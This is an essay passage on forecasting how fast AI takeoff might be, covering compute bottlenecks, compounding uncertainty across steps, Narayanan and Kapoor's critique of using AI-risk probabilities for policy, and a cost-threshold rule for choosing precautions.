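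Estimates of how much computing power limits AI progress need a very wide range because *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives opposite answers, from the same records, on whether research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well it can. Until such trials have results, an engineer's sense that chips are or aren't the real constraint deserves little extra weight.

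Nobody has experience of the last step either. Chan and colleagues calculate that a tenfold acceleration would take about 1.5 years, based on nine doublings of software quality, the first of which takes 4.5 months. They use an average λ of 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. If researchers instead duplicate much of one another's work, so that λ is 0.6, the same returns parameter of about 1.4 means that the acceleration takes 20 doublings and about 37 months. It would then just miss the 2031 deadline, which it meets easily in the first calculation. Both calculations assume that returns stay equally high while software becomes hundreds or even a million times better.

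Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.25 percent. Multiplying the highest gives about 52 percent. If outsiders knew for certain that automation will arrive by 2028 and that the returns parameter will be above 1, the range would run from 1 to 81 percent. If they were instead certain about the last two steps, it would run from 25 to 64 percent. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the steps that no group can judge, and better forecasts of automation would do little to reduce it.

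The midpoints of the ranges multiply to 11 percent, but reporting that as a forecast would be a mistake. Dividing a claim into more steps tends to make it look less likely. If someone splits a step with a 50 percent chance into two and carelessly gives each 50 percent, the combined chance falls to 25 percent. The list also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as AI that speeds up chip production.

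Steady progress would also look unlikely if someone listed everything it requires. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 there will probably be too little new internet data to sustain even today's pace. METR noted in 2025 that sustaining the pace already required a "potentially unsustainable" rate of investment. The low end of the range is therefore not a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

### What missing expertise does to a forecast

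Suppose someone's best guess is that takeoff will take about three years and, because they trust an experienced engineer, they are 80 percent sure it will take between 1.5 and 6 years. They then learn that the engineer has no particular skill at this question. Their best guess might stay at three years if other evidence supports it, but their 80 percent range should widen, say to between 6 months and 18 years. Both ranges are based on the assumption that takeoff is as likely to take half as long as the best guess as it is to take twice as long.

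| Length of takeoff | While trusting the engineer | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 2% | 22% |
| 1 to 9 years | 96% | 57% |
| More than 9 years | 2% | 22% |

Very fast and very slow takeoffs both become about ten times as likely. Losing the expert doesn't favor one over the other, and any reason to change the best guess has to come from evidence about AI.

The lack of experts does not justify setting aside warnings of a fast takeoff, though some people conclude that it does. Anyone who dismisses the warnings has to return to an estimate like the 2 percent in the table, and only a trustworthy expert could justify so much confidence. Predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is also a forecast, and the people who make it are no better trained to do so than the people giving the warnings.

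Society does not have to act as though a fast takeoff is coming just because nobody can rule one out. A 22 percent chance is not a certainty, and precautions have risks of their own. Slowing AI could delay medical cures, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Since both slowing AI and leaving it alone could lead to disaster, the possibility of disaster is not enough to decide between them.

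### The case against basing policy on such probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Much of their reasoning also applies to estimates of takeoff speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do when they use physics and records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones occur. Extinction by AI has no similar cases and no such theory. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster could defend by pointing to a good forecasting record.

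They argue that even a good record doesn't help with rare events. If two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never says less than 1 percent, that forecaster might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the squared rule.

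Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. A democratic government has to explain its reasons when it restricts people's freedom, and "a forecaster felt that the chance was 10 percent" is a very weak explanation. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They warn against a version of Pascal's wager, in which the loss is so large that even a tiny, made-up probability justifies any measure. They accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

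Part of this case is weaker for takeoff speed than for extinction. Most of the disputed probabilities of a fast takeoff are not tiny. In METR's pilot study, for instance, the two groups' medians for a threefold acceleration were 8 and 20 percent, and events can fairly quickly shift the balance of evidence between such figures. There are also data on some inputs, such as the returns parameter. Forecasters disagree less about more ordinary dangers. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

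One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but that is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, and asked that they also help if it is high. This is a sound objection to the essay's confidence about restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions would work.

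The burden of proof is harder to settle. Restrictions limit what companies may do, but a company that set off an intelligence explosion would also impose the consequences on people who never agreed to them. Which side has to justify itself is a question about rights and fairness that can't be resolved with unreliable forecasts.

Waiting for better evidence has a downside too, according to the essay. Chan and colleagues argue that a government would have to prepare before an intelligence explosion, because the explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Another reader added that if people were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, a forecaster might give a fast takeoff a low probability only because they expect governments to intervene.

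### Measures that do not depend on the exact number

A government can often choose sensibly without settling on one probability. A measure is worth its cost if the probability of the danger is higher than

cost of the measure ÷ harm it would prevent if the danger is real

The claim about 2031 had a probability range of 0.25 to 52 percent. Suppose that progress that fast would be dangerous, and that a $1 million measure would then prevent $1 billion of harm. The measure is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.1 percent, so it is worthwhile across the whole range. A $600 million measure that prevents the same harm is worthwhile only above 60 percent, so it isn't worthwhile anywhere in the range. For a $100 million measure, the threshold is 10 percent, so people who read the evidence differently will reach different decisions.

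These costs and harms are invented, and real ones are uncertain. If someone treats the harm as infinite, the threshold is zero and the rule justifies every measure, the problem Narayanan and Kapoor identify. With finite stakes, though, the rule explains why people who disagree about takeoff could support some of the same policies. Requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, as Chan and colleagues propose, costs little compared with halting development and would be useful even if takeoff were slow. Halting development is so costly that its value depends heavily on the probability.

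Better data would be especially valuable for measures whose thresholds fall inside the range. Asking another 25 researchers for their intuitions would hardly narrow the range, but a trial showing whether research labour can replace computing power could rule out a large part of it.
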